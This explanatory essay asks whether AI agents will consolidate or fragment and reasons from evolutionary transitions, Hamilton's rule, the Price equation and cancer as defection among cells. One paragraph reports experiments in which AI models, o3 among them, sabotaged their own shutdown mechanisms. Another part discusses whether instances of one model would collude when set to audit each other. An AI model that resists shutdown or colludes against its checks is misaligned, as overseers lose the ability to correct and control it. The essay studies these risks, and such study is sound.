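# Evolutionary transitions, cancer and corporate mergers as analogies for whether AI agents unify or fragment

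## What would it mean for AI agents to unify or to fragment?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as repairing a program or running part of a business. Companies already use many agents side by side, and a future with far more of them could develop in different ways. The agents might consolidate, meaning that several come to act as fewer, or as one. They might stay separate. Or they might fragment, meaning that one agent, or a closely coordinated group, comes to act as several with different goals. Agents that have consolidated could still fragment later.

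No one has seen highly capable AI agents fully unify or fragment, so people who write about AI risk have reasoned from evolutionary biology and economics, which have longer records. Evolutionary biology describes how organisms that once reproduced on their own became parts of larger ones, as single cells did when they formed bodies, and how some cells still multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer. Economics describes why firms merge, and why they sometimes trade or split up instead. Much technical work on AI safety skips the question of whether agents will unify or fragment. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that most safety methods assume a single powerful system, and argue that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass tasks to one another.

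### A thousand instances at one insurer

An insurance company might run a thousand copies of one AI model to settle claims. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own claim file, instructions and conversation record. All of them use the same weights, the numbers in the model's neural network that are set by training and determine its behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for telling AI agents apart, treats two deployments of the same weights as the same model even if they behave differently in context. Under its scheme, a model keeps its identity until someone retrains it, while an agent (the model plus its instructions and tools) may keep its identity only for the length of a task.

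Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and treat the agent as seeking the highest expected score. Suppose the rule gives 10 points for paying an honest claim, minus 50 for paying a fraudulent one and 0 for passing the file to a human. An instance that puts the chance of fraud at 10 per cent expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points from paying, so it pays. At 20 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it passes the file to a human. A language model contains no such table of points. Its goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memory that nobody fully observes, so a utility function can at best summarise how present systems behave.

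How many agents does the insurer have? *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) raises the same question about a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. There is one agent if we count models, but eighteen if we count instances, including the original. The paper favors counting by goals, and defines an agent as an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals.

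Shared weights don't determine how many agents there are. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that two instances of one model can hold contradictory beliefs at the same moment. At the insurer, this could happen if only one of them has read the police report. Their goals can also differ, even when worded identically. If the insurer gives every instance the rule "one point for each claim that I settle", the thousand of them will compete for the easy files. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, meaning that it counts as met only if the agent itself meets it. Arbel and his co-authors compare this to a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and gets no satisfaction from a friend's ascent.

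Researchers have a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. The same article cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, which tested whether AI models would act to prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take the result as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That reading is shaky because the researchers told the models two things at once, and either the lack of other copies or the permanence of the shutdown could have increased resistance.

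### Four grades of unity

Which system makes a choice is a separate question from what goal the choice serves. With this distinction, relations among AI agents fall roughly into four grades, from loosest to tightest.

1. *Trade between agents with separate goals.* The insurer's agents haggle with those of a repair chain over the price of a bumper. Each side cooperates for as long as the deal serves its own goal.
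2. *Common control by one owner.* The insurer runs its claims model alongside a fraud-detection model from another developer. The two may pull in different directions, but one company can instruct, replace or switch off both.
3. *Shared goals in separate agents.* Every instance works towards the same outcome and would go on doing so if the owner stopped watching. Each still makes its own decisions from its own information.
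4. *One successor agent.* A single agent, with one set of goals and control of all the resources, takes the place of several.

In routine use, AI agents under common control look the same as agents with shared goals. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them, and "thick" identity, which groups AIs by the goals they pursue. The insurer's thousand instances have one owner, whatever their goals. Testing whether they also share goals would mean removing the owner, or offering one instance a gain at the others' expense, and watching how they behave. Even then, behaviour can mislead, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

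Agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals differ. Two AI instances handling insurance claims have miscoordinated if each sends an assessor to the same flooded house. A single successor with one set of records would have sent only one. Sharing goals is therefore different from merging into a single successor, although Arbel and colleagues might well count a tight group with shared goals as one agent already. The tightest such group would be a superorganism, whose members sacrifice themselves for the group much as cells do for a body. *Superorganism* (Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, 2012) summarises Carl Shulman's argument that copied minds could form one.

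Agents move up the scale when one owner gains the power to direct systems that used to answer to several, when separate agents come to hold the same goals, or when one decision-maker replaces many. They move down when those changes reverse. For example, the insurer might sell its fraud department. Its instances might also learn from different customers for a year and end up with different goals. This is value drift, a change in an agent's goals through learning, experience or modification. A single agent might also hand work to subagents whose goals turn out not to match its own. Changing the number of running copies does not itself move agents along the scale. If the insurer starts another thousand instances or switches off 999, only its capacity changes.

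The grades do not form a strict sequence. Rival insurers might rent the same model, for example, and its instances would share whatever goals training gave them despite having different owners and opposed instructions. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one base model to be less misaligned with each other than the members of a mixed group would be, and think agents might form both company-like groups and markets. A group can also behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each only filter content or raise engagement, but together shift the users' politics. They say they know of no real case of such collective agency among advanced AI agents.

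A related term is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic might each be a singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not be monolithic, since it could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Thousands of AIs could therefore still trade with each other inside a singleton, provided one agency had authority over them all. If two AIs were replaced by one successor, however, the result would not be a singleton if rivals of equal power remained.

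### Joining companies and joining AIs

When two AI companies merge, one board takes control of both companies' data centres, contracts and model weights. The models are then under common control, but the merger doesn't change their weights, so each keeps behaving as its own training made it behave unless someone retrains or replaces it.

When two AIs merge, one agent replaces both and pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, pictured this agent as a third AI that maximises a weighted average of the original AIs' utility functions. AIs can merge without any company changing hands, and their owners might not know.

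The same gap appears when a company divides. In a spin-off, a firm turns one of its divisions into an independent company and gives the new shares to its existing shareholders. If an AI company did this and both halves kept a copy of the same weights, there would be two owners but, at least at first, one set of trained dispositions. Figures on how often companies merge or split therefore track changes in ownership, and drawing conclusions about AIs' goals from them requires a further argument.

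Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", with human owners and AI managers, that would hold the money and computing power the AIs need for their goals. A manager that shared control with an AI with different goals would risk losing those resources. Managers would therefore have reason to admit only AIs that share their goals, and corporations that admitted the wrong ones would tend to run out of money. If the argument is right, a corporation's boundary would come to separate AIs that share its managers' goals from those that don't. But the argument works only if AI managers can tell well enough which other AIs share their goals, and the same article gives the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour as one reason humans cannot yet sort AIs by their goals.

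### What hangs on the number of agents

Whether AI agents unify affects the risk of catastrophe. An agent is misaligned if its goals differ from those that people meant it to have. If one misaligned agent holds all the power, nobody can play it off against rivals. Bostrom argues that a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose its people or face intervention by other states, but that a bad singleton, a world with one agency at the top, has none of these correctives. Several agents could check one another, or strike bargains that leave room for human interests. They could also fight, and Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that a good singleton would solve. Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent loyal to its own user would not prevent conflict, because the users' interests may clash. Agents that are supposed to compete may also collude.

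Whether AI agents unify or fragment depends on whether they are distinct in the first place. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, is named after an aspen grove in Utah in which some 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from one root system. The essay criticizes safety schemes that set AIs against each other, because they borrow from game theory the assumption that the players are distinct. It suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the right hand fence with the left. A real fight is hard to start because you know what each hand is about to do. An insurer that has one instance of a model audit another may run into the same problem. The analogy isn't evidence about AI, and researchers would have to measure how far instances of one model would collude.

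### When an analogy counts as evidence

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. That trend is a guide to the future only if its causes persist. Similarly, comparisons with cells or firms are a guide to what AI agents will do only if the causes that unify or fragment cells and firms also apply to AI agents.

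The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case (the source) and a less familiar one (the target) are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. This form alone admits almost any analogy, because any two things are alike in some respect. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally related to the further feature in the source, that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of cause in the target, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the causal explanation. Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the core of this in two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the further one, and there must be reason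 to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the two cases.

A working rule for predictions about AI is that an analogy supports a prediction only if the cause that produced the result in the source case is also present in the target case. Galileo's inference in 1610 that the Moon has mountains meets this rule. Through his telescope he saw points of light on the dark side of the line where sunlight was advancing. On Earth, the rising sun lights high ground first, and light casts shadows on the Moon just as it does here, so high ground was a good explanation there too. If he had also inferred that the lunar peaks had snow, the argument would have failed however closely they resembled the Alps, because snow on the Alps needs moist air and the Moon has none.

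The rule is a little stricter than Bartha's, which requires only that the connection could hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers even Hesse's causal condition arguably too restrictive, and gives a counterexample. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, even though no known cause connected those properties to the attraction. Franklin could test his guess, and he called for the experiment in the same passage. Nobody can yet run an experiment on a world full of highly capable AI agents, so predictions about it depend more on reasoning, and this justifies the stricter rule even though it would exclude analogies like Franklin's. An analogy that fails the rule doesn't support a prediction, but the prediction may still be true, because AI agents might unify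 or fragment for causes that neither cells nor firms have ever had.

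## How did independent replicators become parts of one organism?

Every animal is a collection of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone, and each of those cells descends from two microbes that once lived apart. Biologists call changes like these major transitions. After one, units that once reproduced independently reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 book and a short companion paper, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995). They see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, but suggest that a series of these transitions may explain why some did.

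They also described the transitions as changes in how living things store and pass on information, so their list of eight includes some, such as human language, that didn't fuse free-living creatures into one organism. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that critics faulted the list for lacking theoretical unity. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut it to seven but kept language. Separate replicators (things that get copied, such as genes or cells) most clearly became one individual when genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes merged into the complex cell, cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies.

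### Four unions

The earliest genes probably copied themselves separately inside simple membranes, or protocells. Suppose a protocell needs two kinds of gene to grow, and one kind copies itself faster. The fast gene crowds out the slow one, even though both are lost if the protocell fails. The slow gene can also be lost when the protocell divides. If there are only two copies of it, and each goes to either daughter at random, half of all divisions leave one daughter with none. A chromosome solves both problems by linking the genes, so that they are copied and inherited together. In models that Szathmáry reviews, chromosomes spread even though a longer molecule takes longer to copy.

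The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi began when a bacterium came to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food. Szathmáry describes an emerging consensus that this extra energy allowed cells to run many more genes. Biologists still disagree about whether the host could already swallow other cells when the bacterium arrived.

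Bodies arose when cells stayed together after dividing. Szathmáry counts more than twenty separate origins, though only plants, animals and fungi produced spectacular forms. Insect colonies came last, and in ants, higher termites and some bees and wasps, permanent workers that never mate raise a queen's young.

The biologist David Queller sorted these events into two types. In a fraternal transition, relatives join or stay together, as cells do in a body. In an egalitarian transition, unlike partners join, as the two microbes did. *Evolutionary Connectionism* attributes fraternal unions mainly to economies of scale and egalitarian ones to complementary skills. Conflict also differs between the two. A skin cell can leave reproduction to the egg because the egg carries the same genes, but unlike partners can't leave reproduction to each other. Szathmáry's example is a lichen, a partnership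 of fungus and alga, in which no fungal cell can ever give rise to an algal one. Both partners have to keep reproducing, so the union lasts only if neither can do so at the other's expense.

### From a group to an individual

Many groups cooperate without becoming an organism. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) therefore splits a transition into two steps. First a cooperative group forms, and then the group becomes an individual. The second step involves division of labour, communication and growing dependence among the members. It is complete when the members can no longer reproduce outside the group and so little conflict remains that the group behaves as if it had a single interest. The paper's assessment of some familiar cases shows that a group can meet either condition without the other.

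| Group | Members depend on the group to reproduce | Conflict is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Animal body, honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bee colony | Yes | No |
| Social aphid colony | No | Yes |
| Slime mould, human society | No | No |

*Melipona* bees cannot breed without a colony, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Social aphids cooperate well, but their breeders would manage without the soldiers. Slime mould cells live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only in hard times.

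West and colleagues admit that biologists understand the first step much better than the second. They found almost no research on why members lose abilities they once needed to reproduce.

### Why help at all? Hamilton's rule

A cell that gives up reproduction to serve a body seems to be exactly what natural selection should eliminate. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how such sacrifice can spread. A gene for helping is favoured when

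*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much likelier than average they are to share the gene. Suppose that help costs one offspring and brings the recipient three.

- Between clones, *r* = 1, so *rb* = 3. This exceeds the cost of 1, and helping spreads.
- Between full siblings, *r* = 1/2, so *rb* = 1.5, and helping still spreads.
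- Between first cousins, *r* = 1/8, so *rb* = 0.375, and helping dies out. It would need to bring the cousin more than eight offspring.

Satisfying the rule explains cooperation, but a transition requires more. Siblings will help each other when *b* = 3 but not when *b* = 1.5, even though refusing leaves the family with fewer offspring overall. Clones have no such conflict because each benefits equally from its own offspring and its partner's, so any act that increases the total number of offspring benefits them all.

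Insect families come close to this in another way. If a young female's parents mate only with each other for life, she is equally related (1/2) to her mother's later offspring and to her own. She therefore passes on more of her genes by staying to help raise siblings if that yields even slightly more young than leaving would. Helping a sister breed passes on fewer of the helper's genes per offspring, since she is related to nieces and nephews by only 1/4.

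According to West and colleagues, bodies whose cells cannot live apart evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after division, and the insect transitions happened only where offspring stayed to help parents that mated for life or reproduced asexually. Slime moulds, which form when separate cells gather, never got beyond part-time multicellularity, even though their relatedness is sometimes very high. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness, because it increases cooperation without removing the conflict.

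Other biologists dispute how much relatedness explains. *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* objects that thousands of insect species have the same relatedness between mother and offspring, yet few evolved colonies with workers, so relatedness cannot be the answer. This is a fair objection to the view that relatedness is sufficient, but West and colleagues don't hold that view. They also require some ecological benefit, such as a nest worth defending. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, likewise call strict monogamy necessary but not sufficient. Relatedness limits which lineages can make a transition but doesn't explain why only some of them do.

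Researchers also disagree about whether insect families were ever free of conflict. Boomsma and Gawne infer that none of these transitions required conflict to be reduced before it could begin. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for bodies, whose cells start as clones, but not for colonies. He considers a worker who replaces her mother as queen. The worker gains offspring in place of siblings, and she is related to both by 1/2, so she loses nothing. But her mother gets grandchildren (1/4) instead of offspring (1/2), and the other workers get nieces and nephews (1/4 in species such as termites) instead of siblings (1/2), so they all have reason to resist. In a clone, relatedness is always 1, so this conflict cannot arise.

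### Selection within groups and between them

Hamilton's rule looks at the transition from the helper's side. The same process can be followed from the group's side with an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. For groups of equal starting size, it reads

*w* × Δ*p* = Cov(*w*<sub>g</sub>, *p*<sub>g</sub>) + E(*w*<sub>g</sub> × Δ*p*<sub>g</sub>)

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, Δ*p* is its change over one generation, and *w* is average fitness (offspring per individual). The letter g marks the same quantities for a single group. The covariance, Cov, is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring, so it captures selection between groups. E is an average over the groups and captures change within them.

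In a simple example, group A has 8 cooperators and 2 defectors, and group B has 2 cooperators and 8 defectors. Each individual's fitness is 1 plus twice its group's share of cooperators, minus 0.3 if it cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.3 | 1.1 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
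| Offspring of all cooperators | 18.4 | 2.2 | 20.6 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 23.6 | 13.4 | 37.0 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 78% | 16% | 56% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A, where most of them live, grows faster. Average fitness is 2.36 in A, 1.34 in B and 1.85 overall. Group A is 0.3 above the average share of cooperators and 0.51 above the average fitness, and B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance between share and fitness is 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153. The loss within groups averages 0.048. Subtracting it leaves 0.105, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.85 gives a rise of 0.057 in the cooperators' overall share, or just under six percentage points.

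Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. In this population, 36 per cent of the variation between cooperators and defectors lies between the groups, and this fraction serves as *r*. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.3, *rb* = 0.72, which is greater than *c*.

The gain doesn't last if the groups just keep growing, because defectors out-reproduce cooperators within both A and B in every generation. The cooperators' overall share climbs to about 66 per cent after four generations as A comes to dominate the population. B is then such a small part of the population that A's faster growth adds little, and the overall share falls as cooperators decline within A. By the eleventh generation it is below the initial 50 per cent, and it continues towards zero.

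To keep their advantage, cooperators need new groups to form in a way that makes groups differ again. Mixing everyone and drawing random groups of ten would not be enough here, because each cooperator loses 0.3 in fitness by helping and gets back only 0.2, a tenth of the benefit it creates. Szathmáry calls a helper that lowers its own fitness in absolute terms a strong altruist, and notes that it can spread only if like tends to group with like. Suppose instead that a single individual founds each new group, and that half the founders are cooperators. Every group is then all cooperators, with fitness 2.7, or all defectors, with fitness 1. Defectors have no cooperators to exploit, and the cooperators' share rises from 50 to 73 per cent in one generation.

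The Price equation is an accounting method that doesn't reveal which groups are real. *Design for an Individual* (2022) relays this objection from the philosophers William Wimsatt and Pierrick Bourrat. The paper points out that a biologist could draw a boundary around any set of cells and compute a covariance for it. The equation assumes that the groups live, die and reproduce as units, which is what matters physically.

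### What makes a transition hard to undo

A *bottleneck* is a stage in the life cycle at which the whole is rebuilt from one cell, so the single-founder case from the worked example recurs every generation. A human body begins as one fertilised egg, so its cells start out almost identical, however much its parents' cells had diverged through mutation. A mutant cell that multiplies selfishly in one body usually dies with that body. If the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, and that body fares badly. The bottleneck thus replaces variation within bodies with variation between them, which selection can act on. Boomsma and Gawne consider the bottleneck necessary for complex bodies, though again not sufficient. Mutations still arise as the body grows, which is how cancer starts.

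*Division between reproductive and body cells* takes away most cells' chance of leaving descendants of their own. Some relatives of the green alga *Volvox* have large cells that reproduce and small cells that beat their whip-like tails to keep the colony afloat. Such specialisation raises total output when returns to effort increase. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproducing, and output is the square of effort. If both split their effort evenly, the pair produces 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 of each. If each cell specialises in a different task, the pair produces 1 of each. With diminishing returns, the pair produces more when both cells split their effort. Once body cells have specialised, they can pass on their genes only by helping the reproductive cells.

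*Mutual dependence* often follows from specialisation, as members lose abilities they no longer use. It can also arise by chance, without benefiting either partner. West and colleagues describe how microbes living inside hosts in small asexual populations lose mildly useful genes by accident. The host may evolve to take over the missing function, after which the microbe cannot leave. Some worms, in turn, have lost the ability to excrete their own waste and rely on resident bacteria to do it.

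*Policing* works where relatedness leaves some conflict. Honeybee workers cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, and other workers destroy most of these eggs. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. Because of bees' unusual genetics, a worker is related to a half-sister's son by only 0.125 but to the queen's son by 0.25, so she does better to destroy the half-sister's egg. If the queen mated only once, workers would be full sisters, related to each other's sons by 0.375, and would do better to spare the eggs. Policing is so effective that selection favours workers that don't lay. West and colleagues nonetheless give it a small role in transitions generally, because partial policing provides most of the benefit and selection for complete policing is weak.

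Mitochondria can no longer live on their own because the genes for most of their parts are in the cell's nucleus. Their free-living ancestor must have had well over a thousand genes. Copies of many of these moved into the host's chromosomes, and the originals disappeared. Human mitochondria retain 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins. More than a thousand kinds of protein work inside them, and nearly all are encoded in the nucleus and imported from the rest of the cell.

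Mitochondria also have fewer opportunities to compete, because in most species offspring inherit them from only one parent, so two unrelated stocks rarely meet in the same cell. Bourke counts competition between such stocks among the conflicts that evolution had to settle before bodies could arise. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* supports the emphasis on relatedness with mathematical models of microbes living in hosts. In these models, passing from parent to offspring made the microbes more cooperative mainly because it raised the relatedness of those sharing a host. An egalitarian transition, between unrelated partners such as a mitochondrion and its host, therefore also seems to need fraternal cooperation among close kin, such as the mitochondria in one cell.

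Boomsma and Gawne would make irreversibility part of the definition of a major transition. West and colleagues are less strict, and note that some parasites have lost their mitochondria and that several lineages have lost their plastids, the light-harvesting compartments of plant and algal cells. In these cases the host lost its partner, but the partner did not return to living as a free bacterium.

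### Watching the first steps in the laboratory

All of these locks themselves evolved, which makes it hard to explain how the process began. Selection between groups favours traits such as bottlenecks, but effective selection between groups seems to require such traits already. *Design for an Individual* discusses one proposed solution, called ecological scaffolding. For instance, microbes might form mats around separate reed stems in a pond. When a mat dies, cells from another recolonise the empty stem. The reeds divide the cells into groups, and the deaths create something like group reproduction, before the cells have evolved any traits that would do either. Cells that later evolve ways to maintain the groups themselves no longer need the reeds. The paper concedes that cells might instead evolve ways to escape.

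In two sets of experiments, researchers imposed the scaffold themselves. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom tenth of a millilitre to fresh medium. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so cells in clumps were more likely to be transferred. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. Because the clusters formed from daughter cells that stayed attached to their mothers, rather than from unrelated cells sticking together, they were clonal without the researchers having to arrange it. Large clusters reproduced by shedding smaller ones. Some lines also evolved a higher rate of cell death, and Ratcliff and colleagues interpreted the dead cells as break points that let a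 cluster release more offspring.

In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) followed the yeast through 600 daily rounds of selection. In all five populations that could not use oxygen, clusters grew to about 20,000 times their original size and became visible to the naked eye. Their cells lengthened, and their branches tangled together so that a single broken link no longer split the cluster. Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed the experiment to 1,000 days and found that the yeast had doubled its genome from two sets of chromosomes to four within the first 50 days and kept the extra sets.

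These results suggest that clonal groups can form surprisingly easily, at least in yeast. Yeast may have had an advantage because its distant ancestors were multicellular fungi. The experiments provide much less evidence about the second step. A cell that breaks off a snowflake can still found a new cluster, so the cells in a cluster do not depend on one another as an animal's cells do.

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, asked what happens when a group includes defectors. In an unshaken tube, some mutants of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a glue that holds them in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue uses resources, and further mutants soon appear that live in the mat without making any, until the mat weakens and sinks.

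The researchers ran two regimes for ten generations of mats. In one, they removed the defectors and founded each new mat from glue-making cells. In the other, they used the defectors as seeds. Each mat had to produce defectors, and after the researchers moved these to a new tube, they had to give rise to glue-makers that could build the next mat. Mats competed in sets of eight, and when a line failed, descendants of a surviving line took its place.

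Under the regime that used defectors, mats got better at producing new mats, while their cells grew less well when measured alone. One line evolved a genetic switch that flipped readily between the two cell types. Neither the switch nor the split between group and cell performance appeared when the researchers purged the defectors. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026), who contributed to such work, interprets it as showing that a lineage arising inside a group can become part of how the group develops, as defectors did by serving as something like primitive egg cells.

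Some of the same researchers later argued that the phrase "fitness decoupling" in the 2014 title was an overstatement. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, showed that the fitness of groups and of their cells must be equal when measured over the same period. A cell that grows slowly this week but belongs to a successful mat has more descendants in the long run. The real change in the bacteria was in their traits, as fast growth gave way to a reliable life cycle.

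Both experiments depended on researchers to set the rules for which groups would reproduce. They show what selection on groups can do, but not how often it lasts long enough in nature to have similar effects.

### The transitions that never happened

The record of major transitions contains only successes. Bourke points out that if internal conflict had driven some early bodies or colonies extinct, nobody would see those lineages today. The stability of living organisms is therefore weak evidence that such unions tend to be stable.

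Most lineages never formed a larger individual. Bacteria and archaea have had some 3.5 billion years to do so, and the great majority still live as single cells. Szathmáry accepts that the Earth can still be regarded as a habitat dominated by them. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that the old and new levels of organisation coexist after a transition. Multicellularity has arisen more than twenty times, but this does not indicate a strong tendency, because it could have arisen and did not in an unknown and surely enormous number of single-celled lineages.

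Living species that cooperate closely but have not become one organism help to correct the bias. West and colleagues compared slime moulds with animals, and cooperatively breeding birds with termites, which let them identify clonal founding and lifetime monogamy as conditions rather than coincidences. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, describe many such intermediate forms and say it is unclear whether some of them even have the potential to complete a transition. Slime moulds may have existed in their present form for hundreds of millions of years, so it would be a mistake to assume that they are on their way to becoming animals.

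## Why do cells still defect, and what holds cancer back?

An animal's body is one of the most complete unions that evolution has produced, yet its cells still defect, meaning that they gain at the expense of the whole. While the body lives, cells that divide faster or survive longer than their neighbours leave more descendants. Natural selection within the body can therefore favour a bowel cell that multiplies out of control, even though its descendants usually die later with the body they kill.

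A body's cells start out almost identical, but mutations make them differ. By adulthood, a person's cells have copied their DNA about 30 trillion times, according to *How elephants beat cancer* (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016), and each copying can introduce a cancer-causing mutation. Most mutations either harm a cell's growth or don't affect it. A few let the cell divide when it should rest, and its daughter cells inherit the change. If a mutant line grows by just 1 per cent a week while its neighbours only replace themselves, one cell will have about 31,000 descendants after 20 years. Any of those can then acquire another mutation that speeds up growth further.

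Cancer is therefore evolution by natural selection among the cells of one body. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe it as cheating, which they define as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell an advantage. They don't mean that cheating is an evolved strategy. A cancer cell has no plan, and most of its ancestors were cooperative body cells.

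### Five kinds of cooperation that break down

Aktipis and her co-authors identify five ways that cells must cooperate for a large body to work, and cells can cheat on each in a different way.

| Kind of cooperation | In a healthy body | In cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on proliferation | Most cells divide rarely or never | Cells divide without control |
| Controlled cell death | Damaged and surplus cells destroy themselves | Cells survive when they should die |
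| Division of labour | Cells specialise, for example as muscle or skin | Cells lose their specialised form and work |
| Resource sharing | Blood vessels bring oxygen and food to all tissues | Tumours attract new vessels and take more than their share |
| Care of the shared environment | Cells clear waste and maintain the protein scaffolding between them | Cells break down the scaffolding and invade |

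A tumour need not involve all five. Many tumours are benign, meaning they grow but stay in place. They become malignant, or cancerous, when they invade neighbouring tissue or spread to other parts of the body.

Complex bodies evolved separately at least seven times, in animals, fungi, plants and several groups of algae. If cancer is a breakdown of cooperation, it should turn up in all of these lineages. Aktipis and colleagues searched the literature and found disorganised masses of unspecialised cells in every form of multicellular life, but they had to define cancer broadly. They counted plant galls as cancer-like because the cells grow abnormally, even though they don't spread through the plant as a malignant tumour spreads through an animal. Losing control of growth therefore seems to be a general hazard of multicellular life, while invasion and spread occur in fewer lineages.

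### Why cancer usually takes decades

One mutation is rarely enough to produce a cancer. The classic evidence for this comes from the way that cancer deaths rise with age. Suppose that a cell must go through *k* separate changes in a fixed order, and that each change is rare and equally likely at any age. The number of new cancers per person per year, called the incidence, is then approximately

incidence = *C* × age<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

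where *C* is a constant that combines the number of cells at risk with the rate of each change. The power is *k* − 1 because the first *k* − 1 changes can happen at any time before a given age, and the chance that each has happened grows in proportion to age. The last change has to happen in the year in question, and its chance is the same in every year.

With six changes, incidence rises as the fifth power of age, so doubling age multiplies it by 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. If 10 in every 100,000 people developed a particular cancer each year at age 35, 320 would develop it each year at age 70. With only two changes, the figure at 70 would be 20.

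Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, tested the idea on death rates from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales, for ages 25 to 74. For nine of them, all in the digestive system, death rates rose with age to a power between about 5 and 6.5, which fits six or seven changes. The other eight, which included lung, breast and prostate cancer, didn't follow this pattern closely. Armitage and Doll noted that exposure to the causes of these cancers changes over time. For example, hormone levels shift during life, and the oldest people in their data belonged to generations that had smoked fewer cigarettes.

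The fit doesn't prove that there are six or seven stages. Armitage and Doll noted that fewer would be enough if one of the changes became more likely with age, and that deaths from some other diseases, such as coronary thrombosis, rise with age in a similar way. The model also leaves out selection. Suppose the next change has a one-in-a-million chance per cell per year. It would take a million years on average to occur in a single mutant cell, but only about one year if that cell had grown into a clone of a million. Armitage and Doll's *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (1957) showed that two stages could produce a steep rise with age if cells multiply faster after the first. The number of stages is uncertain, but both models explain why cancer is much rarer at 30 than at 70.

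### Layers of defence

*DNA repair* acts first. Enzymes correct most copying errors and other damage before a cell divides and passes them on. Species whose body cells accumulate mutations faster should therefore get more tumours. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023 preprint) found this pattern for tumours in general among the nine species with available mutation rates. The trend for malignant tumours was similar but not statistically significant, and the sample was very small.

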